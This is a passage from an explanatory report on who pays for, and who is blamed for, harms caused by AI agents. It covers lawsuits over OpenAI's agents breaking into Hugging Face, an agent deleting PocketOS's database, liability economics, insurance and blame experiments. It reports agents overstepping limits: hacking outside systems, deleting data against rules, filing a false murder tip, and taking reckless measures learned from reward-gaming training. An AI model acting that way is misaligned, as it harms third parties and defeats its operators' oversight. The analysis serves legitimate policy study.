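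A lawsuit against OpenAI tests whether claimants can close the gap. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued the company in California on 29 September 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. California's computer crime law covers anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes somebody else to. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST accuses OpenAI's employees or officers of causing the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness", meaning they deliberately avoided learning the truth. LASST bases this accusation partly on OpenAI's decisions to switch off its cyber safeguards and to give agents tasks they could not solve as intended.

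LASST also cites California's new ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes LASST's argument that OpenAI both developed and deployed the agents and is "thus responsible". The ban helps LASST because OpenAI cannot win merely by saying that its agents acted alone. But LASST still has to prove knowledge. The warnings OpenAI received before it resumed its tests are useful evidence of this, though they do not show that anyone expected an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about, which makes wilful blindness harder to prove, but a claimant could still argue that the fixes were careless.

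The court may never rule on intent, because California's Unfair Competition Law requires LASST to show an injury of its own, and LASST was not a victim of the break-in. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief officials and the public about the incident. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, had not. LASST is asking the court to forbid further unauthorised access and is not seeking damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

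On 12 November four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, brought a much broader case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want to block further development of frontier AI, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Examples in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) include the false murder tip, an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. The complaint also cites predictions of catastrophe by the companies' leaders. A judge could accept that agents broke the law in every listed case and still refuse to stop all frontier development.

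State officials have more power to investigate than these groups. Florida's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in June, asked a court on 28 September to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face break-in. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, a proposed Rhode Island law would presume that an AI system had whatever mental state a tort claim requires, unless the defendant proved otherwise.

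### From a customer's database to a stranger's system

The table compares a model maker's position under US law in three cases. In two of them, a business's agent deletes the business's database, including its customers' records.

| | The business sues over its own lost database | Its customers sue over their lost records | A stranger sues after a developer-run agent breaks in |
|---|---|---|---|
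| Contract | The maker's terms cap the claim if the business bought from the maker | Customers have usually not accepted the maker's terms | The stranger has usually not accepted any terms |
| Type of loss | Deleted data may count as property | Deleted records may count if they belonged to the customers, but lost bookings usually do not | Deleted data may count, but copied data usually does not |
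| Others at fault | The business, the tool builder and the host | The same companies, but usually not the customers | The developer's suppliers, and perhaps the stranger's own security |
| Hacking law | Unlikely to apply if the business gave the agent access | Unlikely to apply for the same reason | May apply if the stranger can prove knowledge or intent |

PocketOS would have a weak claim against Anthropic. It would have to show that the model was defective or that Anthropic was careless, and persuade a court that deleted data is property. It would also have to explain why it kept a powerful token in a readable file and had no recent backup elsewhere. Even a court that blamed the model might decide that PocketOS was mostly at fault.

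A car rental firm whose bookings disappeared had made none of those mistakes and had not agreed to a limit on Anthropic's liability, so it could in principle recover its whole loss if it proved fault and owned the deleted records. The hard part would be persuading a court that Anthropic owed a duty of care to a business it had never dealt with. Suing PocketOS for breach of contract would be much simpler, so the rental firm would have a strong reason to pursue Anthropic only if PocketOS's contract capped the claim or PocketOS could not afford to pay. A small software company could easily be unable to pay, because it may have hundreds of customers and few assets.

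Hugging Face has an even stronger claim. OpenAI both made and operated the model, so it can't blame a customer, and it holds the records a court would need. It could point to flaws in another company's software and in Hugging Face's own systems, and any terms Hugging Face accepted as OpenAI's supplier might also affect the claim. But the flaws would be more likely to reduce the damages than to defeat the claim, because a company that tests a model's ability to exploit flaws can foresee that the model will exploit real ones if it escapes.

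How much OpenAI would have to pay is less certain. Hugging Face's largest measurable loss is probably the cost of the cleanup. The company has not published that cost or sued to recover it.

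## Who can prevent these losses most cheaply?

To decide who should pay for an agent's mistake, courts mostly look at whether someone broke a promise or was careless, while economists who study accidents look for the party that could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost. A model maker might be blameless in law even if it could prevent thousands of losses cheaply, or it might be partly at fault for a loss that its customer could have avoided with a $50 backup.

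### The economic test

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the sum of the harm accidents do and the money people spend on avoiding them. Liability should therefore fall on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party best placed to compare these two costs and act on the result. That party will take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it prevents, and will otherwise pay for the harm.

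The economist Steven Shavell compared how negligence and strict liability affect a company's decision to take precautions. Suppose a $60 precaution would prevent $100 in expected harm, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Under negligence, a court that calculates correctly will find the company careless if it omits the precaution, so the company spends $60 to avoid $100 in expected liability. Under strict liability, the company takes the same precaution because it must pay for any harm it causes.

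Negligence requires the court to know which precautions exist and what they cost, while under strict liability only the company needs to know. Negligence also does little to stop people from doing too much of a risky activity. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* includes the classic example of a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. Few judges would call this careless, although it endangers more pedestrians. Strict liability would make the driver weigh the view against the extra danger.

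Strict liability gives victims who expect full compensation less reason to protect themselves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies Shavell's analysis to agents and warns that if several parties can each reduce a risk, any party with nothing to lose will spend too little on prevention. In its example, a human supervisor who approves an agent's last step may be liable for an error, while the designer of the faulty memory system behind it is not.

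### What each party can do

A model maker pays once to train and test its model to stop before irreversible actions, and every operator that uses the model benefits. A tool builder's approval prompts take users' time, and users who see too many may stop reading them. Each operator has to pay for its own access limits and backups, but only the operator knows which of its data most needs protecting.

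The cloud host, which is easy to overlook, may be the party that can most cheaply prevent losses like the one at PocketOS. Railway, the host in that case, only had to extend an existing delay to requests from software, which was probably inexpensive.

Haykel argues that developers are often better placed than other parties because they control an agent's design, training data and safety protocols, while users typically lack expertise and meaningful control. Anat Lior likewise told Axios that frontier developers are often best positioned to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share. This is convincing for a shopper whose agent buys eggs, but less so for a software company, which has its own engineers and decides where to keep its passwords.

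*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a more detailed division of liability for agents that certified companies run on a user's behalf. The agent's provider would be liable for actions outside the user's instructions, and the platform for careless authentication or interface security. The user would be liable for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding a required warning. Under these principles, Cursor and Railway would bear most of the loss in the PocketOS case, because PocketOS did not knowingly override anything. But the principles would give PocketOS little reason to keep a recent backup.

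### How far can makers reduce destructive actions?

Developers now have substantial but imperfect control over how a model behaves, according to Ramakrishnan. They can train it with examples of good responses and data based on written principles. OpenAI's safety reports on its Codex coding models include a test of whether a model avoids destroying data. Scores rose from about 0.66 out of 1 for GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025, to about 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI had trained the newer models with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the models for leaving those edits alone. If the scores are pass rates, failures on this test fell by almost two-thirds.

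Training can also cause these mistakes. In a May 2026 report by METR, which Ramakrishnan quotes, developers described models that took "reckless excessive measures" to finish difficult tasks. METR inferred that this behavior came from training that rewards a model for satisfying an automatic grader. Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed training exercises supports that explanation. If bad training causes a large share of mishaps, the model's maker has to fix it, because an operator cannot.

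Safeguards can fail against the very danger they were designed for. OpenAI's Operator bought eggs despite a safeguard against unapproved purchases. Haykel cites this as evidence that agents can cause harm even when their design isn't grossly negligent. Safeguards can also have side effects. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that passes queries on some topics to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. An automatic switch to Opus 4.8 may have contributed to the loss of a developer's 700 GB home directory.

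This evidence suggests that developers can prevent many destructive actions, but a business cannot predict from a developer's own test score how many real losses the training will prevent. Limits on access are more predictable because they work regardless of how the model behaves.

### A worked example

As a made-up example, suppose 100,000 operators use the same model, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance every year of an agent mishap that costs $200,000. Each operator's expected loss is $200 a year, and their combined expected loss is $20 million a year.

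The maker can spend $5 million a year on a fix that halves the risk. Each operator can also take precautions that cut its own risk by 90%. The table shows what happens if those precautions cost $150 or $50 per operator, assuming that the two measures work independently.

| Who acts | Cost of precautions | Remaining losses | Total cost | Gain over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $20m | $20m | – |
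| Maker only | $5m | $10m | $15m | $5m |
| Operators only, at $150 each | $15m | $2m | $17m | $3m |
| Both, at $150 each | $20m | $1m | $21m | –$1m |
| Operators only, at $50 each | $5m | $2m | $7m | $13m |
| Both, at $50 each | $10m | $1m | $11m | $9m |

If precautions cost each operator $150, the maker is the cheapest avoider, even though the operators' precautions prevent more losses. The two measures have the same net benefit at $130 per operator, and below that, such as at $50, the operators are the cheapest avoiders. Having both the maker and the operators act is never the best choice here, because adding the second measure prevents too little further loss to justify its cost.

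The number of operators matters too, because the maker's cost is fixed. The maker's fix would cost $5 million whether it prevented $1 million in losses among 10,000 operators or $100 million among a million. With a million operators, the operators' own precautions would be the better choice only if they cost each operator less than $85. The maker of a popular model is therefore more likely to be the cheapest avoider than the maker of a specialised one.

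Real operators also differ in how easily they can prevent losses. A cloud company may be able to restrict an agent's access in an afternoon, while a dentist's office would have to hire somebody to do it. A rule that puts every loss on one type of party will put some losses on a party even though another could have prevented them more cheaply.

### Why contracts protect customers better than strangers

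If the maker's fix is the cheaper one, operators may get it even if the maker isn't legally liable for their losses. If the fix saves each operator $100 a year in expected losses and costs the maker $50 per operator, the maker could raise its price by $75 and both would be better off. Bargaining can also make up for a rule that puts liability on the wrong party. If the maker had to pay for losses that operators could prevent for $50, it could offer a discount to operators who keep good backups.

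Software companies have long used contracts to divide risks, and Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that tort liability could halt the industry's dynamism.

But customers will pay for a safer model only if they can recognise it. With a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year, most operators could use either version for decades without a mishap. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) also points out that market pressure is weaker if harm is hard to detect or changing suppliers is expensive.

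Strangers whom an agent might harm cannot bargain with its operator or maker. A courier who might lose a day's work because of some shop's agent has no practical way to find that shop beforehand and pay it to be careful. Without liability, neither the operator nor the maker has a financial reason to consider the courier's loss. Suppose each operator's precautions cost $100 and prevent $180 in expected losses, but half of those losses fall on strangers. The operator would save only $90, so it would not spend the $100.

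### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil wants frontier developers to be strictly liable for such losses. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares these developers to people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger, who must compensate a neighbour they injure even if they took precautions.

Weil's argument rests partly on the claim that negligence law is too narrow. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have been safer. Weil expects courts to ask only whether an AI company used established safety methods, not whether it should have built a system that nobody yet knows how to make safe. A strictly liable developer would have a reason to invent better safety methods.

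Weil also argues that liability works when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Regulators have to settle that question before setting a rule, but a developer that expects to pay for any harm has to make its own estimate of the danger, and it loses money if that estimate is too low.

Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that applies a narrow version of this idea. In Weil's example, a user asks an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly uses phishing emails to steal people's identities. A victim would have to show that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable without proof that it had been careless.

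Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, makes the most detailed case against broad strict liability, arguing in part that negligence covers more than Weil suggests. Releasing a model despite a serious danger that nobody can control may itself be negligent. A British judge once made a similar point about cricket, saying that people shouldn't play it on a ground where it creates a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers instead claimed that they had taken reasonable precautions. This is some evidence against Weil's prediction, but few of these cases have reached a verdict.

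Another objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm their models do while other people receive much of the benefit. A developer might therefore make its model refuse too many questions about safe doses of a medicine. An agent whose maker paid for every bad deletion might refuse to delete anything, leaving users to do routine work by hand. In response, Weil proposes subsidising beneficial AI separately. Ramakrishnan replies that even a well-subsidised developer would still want its model to withhold any answer that might lead to a lawsuit, unless the subsidy rewarded that particular kind of answer.

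Ramakrishnan would instead extend negligence law. If a model did something closely resembling a serious crime, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect, a jury could infer from that alone that the developer had been careless. Developers would also owe a duty of care to people who suffered purely financial loss from a model's conduct, if that conduct resembled serious human wrongdoing. These changes would help Hugging Face with two of its main legal difficulties, but a developer could still escape liability by proving that it had been careful.

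### Careless operators

If makers paid for every loss, operators would have less reason to be careful. In the example above, suppose precautions cost each operator $50 and the law made the maker compensate operators in full. No operator would spend the $50 unless the maker gave it a reason to. The maker would install its own fix, and the total cost would be $15 million a year instead of $7 million.

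Courts can reduce this problem by holding victims responsible for their own carelessness. Haykel explains that 12 US states reduce a victim's compensation in proportion to the victim's share of the fault, however large. Another 33 deny compensation when that share reaches a threshold. A victim who is 50% at fault gets nothing in 10 of these states and half in the other 23. Four states and the District of Columbia deny compensation to a victim who is even 1% at fault. PocketOS could receive a large share of its losses in one state and nothing in another. Haykel worries that developers will too easily push users' share of the fault over these thresholds.

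A stranger has usually done nothing careless, so this defence would not protect the maker from a stranger's claim. The maker would have to pay and then try to recover a share from the operator. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that carelessly retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases. If the original developer had to pay for a wrong diagnosis, it might stop supplying models for such work. SB 358 largely avoids this problem, because a victim cannot use the bill against the developer if the university could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

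Makers might also respond by taking over their customers' work. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, October 2026) lists this among the possible downsides. A maker that has to pay for losses caused by a bookkeeper's badly configured agent may prefer to sell bookkeeping itself, because it can then control the agent's access, approval steps and backups. One company would then have the means and the incentive to prevent mistakes. But small software companies would lose business, and more of the economy would depend on a few developers.

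### A bill for catastrophes only

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced technology, proposes strict liability only for the worst outcomes. Its model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), covers harm that includes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The total can come from one event or build up over 12 months. The bill applies only to general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and are capable of causing such harm.

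No published agent mishap comes close to these thresholds. In the worked example, 100 operators together lose $20 million a year, so the losses would have to be 50 times as large to reach $1 billion. The bill therefore addresses what agents might do in future, and would not have helped PocketOS, the rental firms or Hugging Face.

The bill exempts operators and prevents developers from using contracts to make others cover their liability. These rules protect small companies that cannot test or repair a model. But the exemption would also cover a power company that gave an agent unrestricted control of its grid, even though that company could well be the one able to prevent the loss most cheaply. Victims could still sue the power company for negligence, because the bill leaves existing claims in place, but they would have an easier claim against the developer.

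The bill's treatment of *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run, is more contentious. A developer that releases one would be strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions. The developer can prevent harm most cheaply before release, because afterward it can't withdraw the model or force users to install a fix. Strict liability would encourage more testing before release, but it might also deter developers from releasing such models at all. Ramakrishnan notes that open models let outsiders do safety research and reduce the market power of large companies.

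In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi rejects automatic immunity for open models, comparing it to the discredited idea that charities should not have to pay for the harm they do. That argument supports applying ordinary negligence law to open releases, but it doesn't show that their developers should be strictly liable. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) accepts that liability cannot cover every harm. For example, if a rival learned from an open model and another company then rushed out a dangerous system to stay ahead, no court would plausibly hold the open model's developer liable.

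### Is advanced AI like dynamite?

Legislatures could pass such bills, but courts can already apply strict liability to *ultrahazardous activities*, which remain seriously dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Porcaro (2026), who teaches law at Duke University, argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that advanced AI belongs in this category because its hacking ability is growing and its safeguards will always be imperfect. Porcaro's approach would spare juries from deciding what counts as reasonable care in cutting-edge research. The company hosting a model and the person using it might each be liable for a victim's entire loss, so a careless operator would not escape liability.

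Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved this doctrine for activities that threaten physical harm, whereas agents have mostly caused financial loss and exposed data. Ramakrishnan adds that courts usually apply it to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, and not to common activities. Millions of people use AI models for ordinary office work. It would also be hard to distinguish a model that can attack a power grid from one that finds flaws in code so that engineers can fix them.

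These objections are weaker for developer-run agents. OpenAI ran the model itself, with its cyber safeguards switched off, rather than selling a dangerous model to somebody who misused it. Few companies run such tests, so the activity is not in common use. Such testing resembles blasting much more than a shop's use of an agent to issue refunds does. OpenAI was also better placed than its victims to prevent the harm.

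### Damages too large to pay

Liability cannot deter a company from risking more than it owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a 2% risk of causing $200 billion in harm. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The table adds to this example the expected losses for the company, which can lose no more than $5 billion, and for society as a whole.

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Company's expected loss | Society's expected loss |
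|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $4bn |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $50m | $2bn |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $25m | $1bn |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $5m | $200m |

The advanced programme is best for society. Under strict liability, a developer that cares only about money picks the basic one, because the advanced programme costs $40 million more and saves it only $25 million. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here because a careful developer can escape liability altogether. If courts treated the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would choose it, paying $50 million instead of an expected $60 million.

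But a negligence rule would not make the comprehensive programme worthwhile for the developer either. Its total expected loss is only $100 million, so it would not spend $200 million to avoid it. If courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would do better to install the basic one and risk bankruptcy.

Weil proposes charging developers for near misses. In Weil's example, an agent recruits 100 people for a drug trial by deception, causing each of them $100,000 in harm. If a jury found that using the agent had also created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from the catastrophe would be $2 billion. The court would divide that amount among the victims, awarding each $20 million in *punitive damages*, which are paid on top of compensation.

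That award would be 200 times the compensation. Weil acknowledges that courts dislike such high multiples and normally require malice or recklessness, so a legislature might have to change the law. Juries would also struggle to tell a 0.2% chance from a 0.02% chance, and using the lower figure would reduce the award tenfold. Weil replies that regulators must make similar estimates with less information, because they act before anything has gone wrong. The method depends on smaller accidents happening first. The Hugging Face break-in is the kind of case Weil has in mind, since the agents gained far more control than they used.

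### Insurance

Insurance could make developers pay for a danger before any accident happens. Weil would require developers to carry more insurance as their models gain dangerous capabilities. Insurers would then examine each model and charge more for riskier ones. A developer that could neither buy insurance nor raise enough money to cover the risk itself could not release the model. *Delegation Rights* also suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to buy insurance or set money aside as a bond.

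Insurers have been cautious about covering AI. In late 2025 several large US insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude it from some business policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm arising from generative AI in general liability policies. A shop whose policy has such a clause might discover only after its agent harms people that the policy won't pay them.

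Other companies have begun to sell insurance specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market that pays for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for agents with an audit against its own safety standard. An insurer could use an audit to reward precautions that a model maker never sees, such as separate backups and keys with narrow permissions. But a policy tied to average performance might not cover a single disastrous deletion by an agent that otherwise works well.

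Insurers struggle to price these policies because businesses rarely report mishaps. Ramakrishnan adds that general-purpose models have so many possible uses that developers cannot easily foresee, or insure against, every harm they might cause. Claims may also arrive together, because a faulty model update could cause the same error in thousands of shops on the same day, whereas a fire in one shop does not make a fire in another city more likely. Insurers can limit that exposure by capping what they pay, though a cap leaves the largest losses with the operator, the maker or the victims.

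## Whom do people blame?

Blame often differs from legal liability. Under strict liability, a company can owe damages for an accident that nobody blames it for. A contract or the economic loss rule may also protect a company from owing anything, even when most people blame it. Blame still matters in court because US juries often decide how to divide fault, and it can also affect which companies lose customers.

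### Experiments with agents

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the US to read about an AI system that hacks hundreds of bank accounts, then rate each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the average ratings from groups of 52 to 81 people.

| Version of the story | AI | User | Developer |
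|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 47 | 87 | not in the story |
| User asks only for money and the AI chooses hacking | 74 | 50 | not in the story |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 | not in the story |
| User orders the hacking, and the developer knew of the danger | 49 | 88 | 78 |
| User asks only for money, and the developer skipped safety tests | 68 | 36 | 82 |

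The last version is the most like a mishap, because neither the user nor the developer wanted a crime. The developer received the most blame, 1.55 standard deviations more than the user, where 0.8 counts as a large difference. People were lenient towards the user even though he had left the agent unattended while he went grocery shopping. But in the story, proper tests could have revealed the problem, so a developer that had tested its model carefully might receive much less blame.

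In another version, a language model planned the hacking and a separate "agentic tool" carried it out. Participants blamed the tool slightly more than the model (79 to 70), and the user's rating fell to 28. But they were rating software, so the results don't show how they would divide blame between the tool's developer and the model's developer.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that uses a story much closer to the real database deletions. Two neighbours, a restaurant owner and the owner of an electronics shop, share a web server. The restaurant owner asks an agent to fix a slow website. The agent finds the server full and deletes old files without asking, which costs the electronics shop $100,000. The shop's owner had set up the server, left the files unlabelled and ignored two emails recommending free backups.

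The researchers recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors, taught them a simplified legal test for fault, and then gave each of them two of four stories. The results are about legal fault, not moral blame. In the database story, 37% of the verdicts gave the AI itself some of the fault. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked the jurors to divide the fault again.

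Across all four stories, the AI had received a share of the blame in 97 verdicts. In 71 of them (73%), at least part of that share moved to the victim or the user instead of the company that had built and deployed the AI. Some of this shift is arithmetic, since removing one share makes the others grow. After adjusting for this, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). The shop owner who had skipped the backups ended up with 41% of the fault on average.

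That is close to the 50% at which some states deny compensation. One juror who learned of such a rule lowered the shop owner's share of the blame from 50% to 49%, but few others made a similar change. Only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed a legal threshold after jurors learned of it, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that was not told of one.

Neither experiment includes the model maker, tool builder and operator as separate parties. Nobody has measured how the public would divide blame for a case like PocketOS among Anthropic, Cursor, Railway and PocketOS itself.

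### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when a system they only partly controlled fails. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) explains that, in this metaphor, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots reacted wrongly. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, quotes Elish's argument that no certification covers how pilots and automation interact, so only the pilot is left to blame unless the autopilot malfunctioned in a way its own certification recognises. The paper predicts that a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot's advice will likewise be blamed for missing a dangerous recommendation.

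Experiments have found this pattern when a person and a machine share a task. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which 1,801 people judged two-member bank lending teams that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI than when it was another human (0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations). They did so even when they had to imagine being that employee. The researchers did not preregister the studies, and the AI was a teammate, not an agent working alone.

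The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* reports that almost 5,000 respondents blamed the human more when a human and an automated car both made mistakes that led to a crash. But *The Double Standard of Ownership* notes that in other studies people often blamed self-driving cars more than they blamed humans for similar accidents.

The crumple zone should weaken as AI becomes more autonomous. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute their result to people seeing the AI as less free to choose than its human colleague. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, the user's blame fell from 87 to 50 when the AI itself chose to hack. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no further difference.

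People probably also blame a user less when the agent ignored the user's instruction. In *Who's to Blame*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 people on driving, medicine and military decisions. In the first two, people gave more blame to whichever party had broken a norm, human or machine. If that carries over to business software, Lemkin, whose agent deleted a database during a code freeze, should get less blame than Grigorev, who approved the command that destroyed his database.

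The effect should be weakest when no human is closely involved. *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024), a set of studies on vehicles and soldiers, found that people shifted blame to other parties as the driver or soldier became less involved or knew less about the machine's programming. For example, no employee was approving each step when an Anthropic model submitted a false murder tip.

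Safety measures can also create a crumple zone. If the kettle shop's agent had asked a clerk to approve all 900 refunds in one batch, the clerk would have become the obvious person to blame, even though someone else had chosen the agent and set no daily limit on its key.

### Who got the blame for PocketOS?

In his post, Crane blamed "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors", meaning Cursor and Railway. He also blamed the industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it was making those connections safe. Priebe quotes this second criticism approvingly.

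Many engineers instead asked why PocketOS had left itself so exposed. On a forum for FreeBSD, an operating system, a user reposted the opening of Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The first reply asked, "Who gives an AI agent enough control to delete vital data and all backups?" Another user listed six places where they kept copies of their own code. Others were more sympathetic. One pointed out that a large, constantly changing database is harder to copy than code, and another thought the hosting company should have provided backups and made deletion harder.

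This was one small thread, and nobody appears to have surveyed engineers or the public about the case. Still, the criticism is consistent with the mock trial results, in which jurors put a large share of the fault on a business owner who had neglected backups.

Anthropic hardly featured in this argument, whereas Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the developer most. This may be because the participants were told that the developer had skipped safety tests, while Crane's post gave a lot of detail about tokens and backups but didn't say how Anthropic had tested its model.

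### The written confession

The agent wrote an account of its own failure that read like a confession, which reporters don't get from most software faults. Chandler's headline said the agent admitted violating guardrails, and Live Science quoted a line from the account in its own headline. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) quoted the agent's statement that it had guessed and "didn't verify", then said that the agent had a rule against destructive commands and "broke the rule anyway". The rule the agent quoted covered only git commands, so its account made the violation look clearer than it was. Priebe complains that such coverage focused on the AI and usually left out the recovery of the data.

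The confession may have led readers to blame the model maker more by making the agent look reckless, or to blame every company involved less by making the agent look like an independent wrongdoer. No experiment has tested either effect.

The text is some evidence of what the agent did, because anyone can compare it with the session record. It is much weaker evidence of why the agent did it, because Crane had asked the agent to explain itself, and a question that implies wrongdoing invites an apology. An agent could naturally write "I guessed" whether or not it did anything like guessing. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) calls such self-explanations a "post-hoc mirage" and argues that policymakers should rely on records that the surrounding systems make at the time.

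The forum users argued about this too. One wrote that you might as well say "my tarot deck confessed to me". Another defended the word as reasonable shorthand for software that lists the rules it has broken. The most useful suggestion, from a third user, was to recreate the event in a closed environment with fake data. An investigator could run the task many times, changing one detail at a time. If the agent stopped deleting volumes once the rule clearly covered them, the wording of the rule would be a likely cause, and if it kept deleting them, the cause would be something else.

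Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence than an explanation it gives after being accused, because the accusation cannot have influenced it. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had records of such reasoning. Even these records may leave out some of the causes of an action.

### When there is no customer to blame

Coverage of the Hugging Face break-in named the developer much more prominently than coverage of the PocketOS incident did. A typical PocketOS headline, according to Priebe, was "AI Agent Deletes Company's Entire Database in 9 Seconds", which didn't name the agent's developer. After OpenAI identified the Hugging Face attackers as its own, they were "OpenAI's rogue AI agents" in Nolan's headline and "OpenAI's agents" in Moon's. Forlini's headline contrasted Hugging Face's detailed report with the seven bullet points OpenAI had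 published.

These few headlines are not a systematic count. OpenAI is far better known than Cursor or Railway, so headlines would probably have named it even if a customer had been involved. But reporters covering PocketOS had to choose among four companies with competing accounts, whereas OpenAI was both model maker and operator. Much of the later criticism concerned OpenAI's own conduct, such as the warnings it had received and how long it kept quiet about other websites.

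No experiment has compared a developer-run agent with a customer's agent that does the same damage. Existing studies suggest the developer would get more of the blame because there would be no user to share it, but that is only a guess. The developer's rating was already 82 in a story that included a user.

### Does calling an agent "rogue" excuse companies?

Brinsa argues that an agent's autonomy results from choices by the people who selected the model, gave it credentials and decided when it had to ask for approval, and that saying "the agent went rogue" leaves those people out. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has likewise promised to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Killoran and Park (2026) warn in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that treating an AI as responsible lets designers and institutions escape scrutiny.

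But Killoran and Park don't want institutions to dismiss people who blame the AI, because their complaints can reveal what went wrong. "I don't know how it works" suggests the system is too opaque, and "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests people had no way to intervene.

One objection to Brinsa is that a company selling an agent has little reason to call it "rogue", because the label makes the product sound dangerous. Companies' behaviour gives this objection some support. Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI", which Railway had not made. Amazon, which sells the coding agent Kiro, attributed its December interruption to user error. Anthropic at first described its models' break-ins as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. The label is therefore more useful to a host or an operator than to the company that made the agent. Excuses can also annoy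 people. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbots, some participants thought companies were using disclaimers to deflect blame.

There is little direct evidence on the effect of such language. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave 122 students one of two accounts of a medical chatbot whose advice had put people in hospital. One account made the chatbot the actor, and the other presented it more as the company's tool. In a statistical model, the first account reduced the responsibility students assigned to the company. But the company's average responsibility rating, before any modelling, was slightly higher with that account (72 out of 100, against 69), so the effect is at best small. Nobody has run a similar test with an agent or with the word "rogue".

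People may excuse a company even without such language. Nguyen and colleagues found almost no link between blaming the AI and seeing everyday AI systems as humanlike. They never called the agent rogue in their database story, but one juror assigned the agent 65% of the fault and declined to blame the company separately because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

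## Are these mishaps vivid enough to move the public?

People may blame a company for a mishap, but they will press for new rules only if it holds their attention. Research on risk and disasters helps predict which mishaps will. By the standards of that research, the Hugging Face break-in was more alarming than any deleted database, although the measured damage was small. American polls in 2026 found wide support for regulating AI, but much of that support predated the break-in, and most voters ranked other issues higher.

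### What makes a harm stir people

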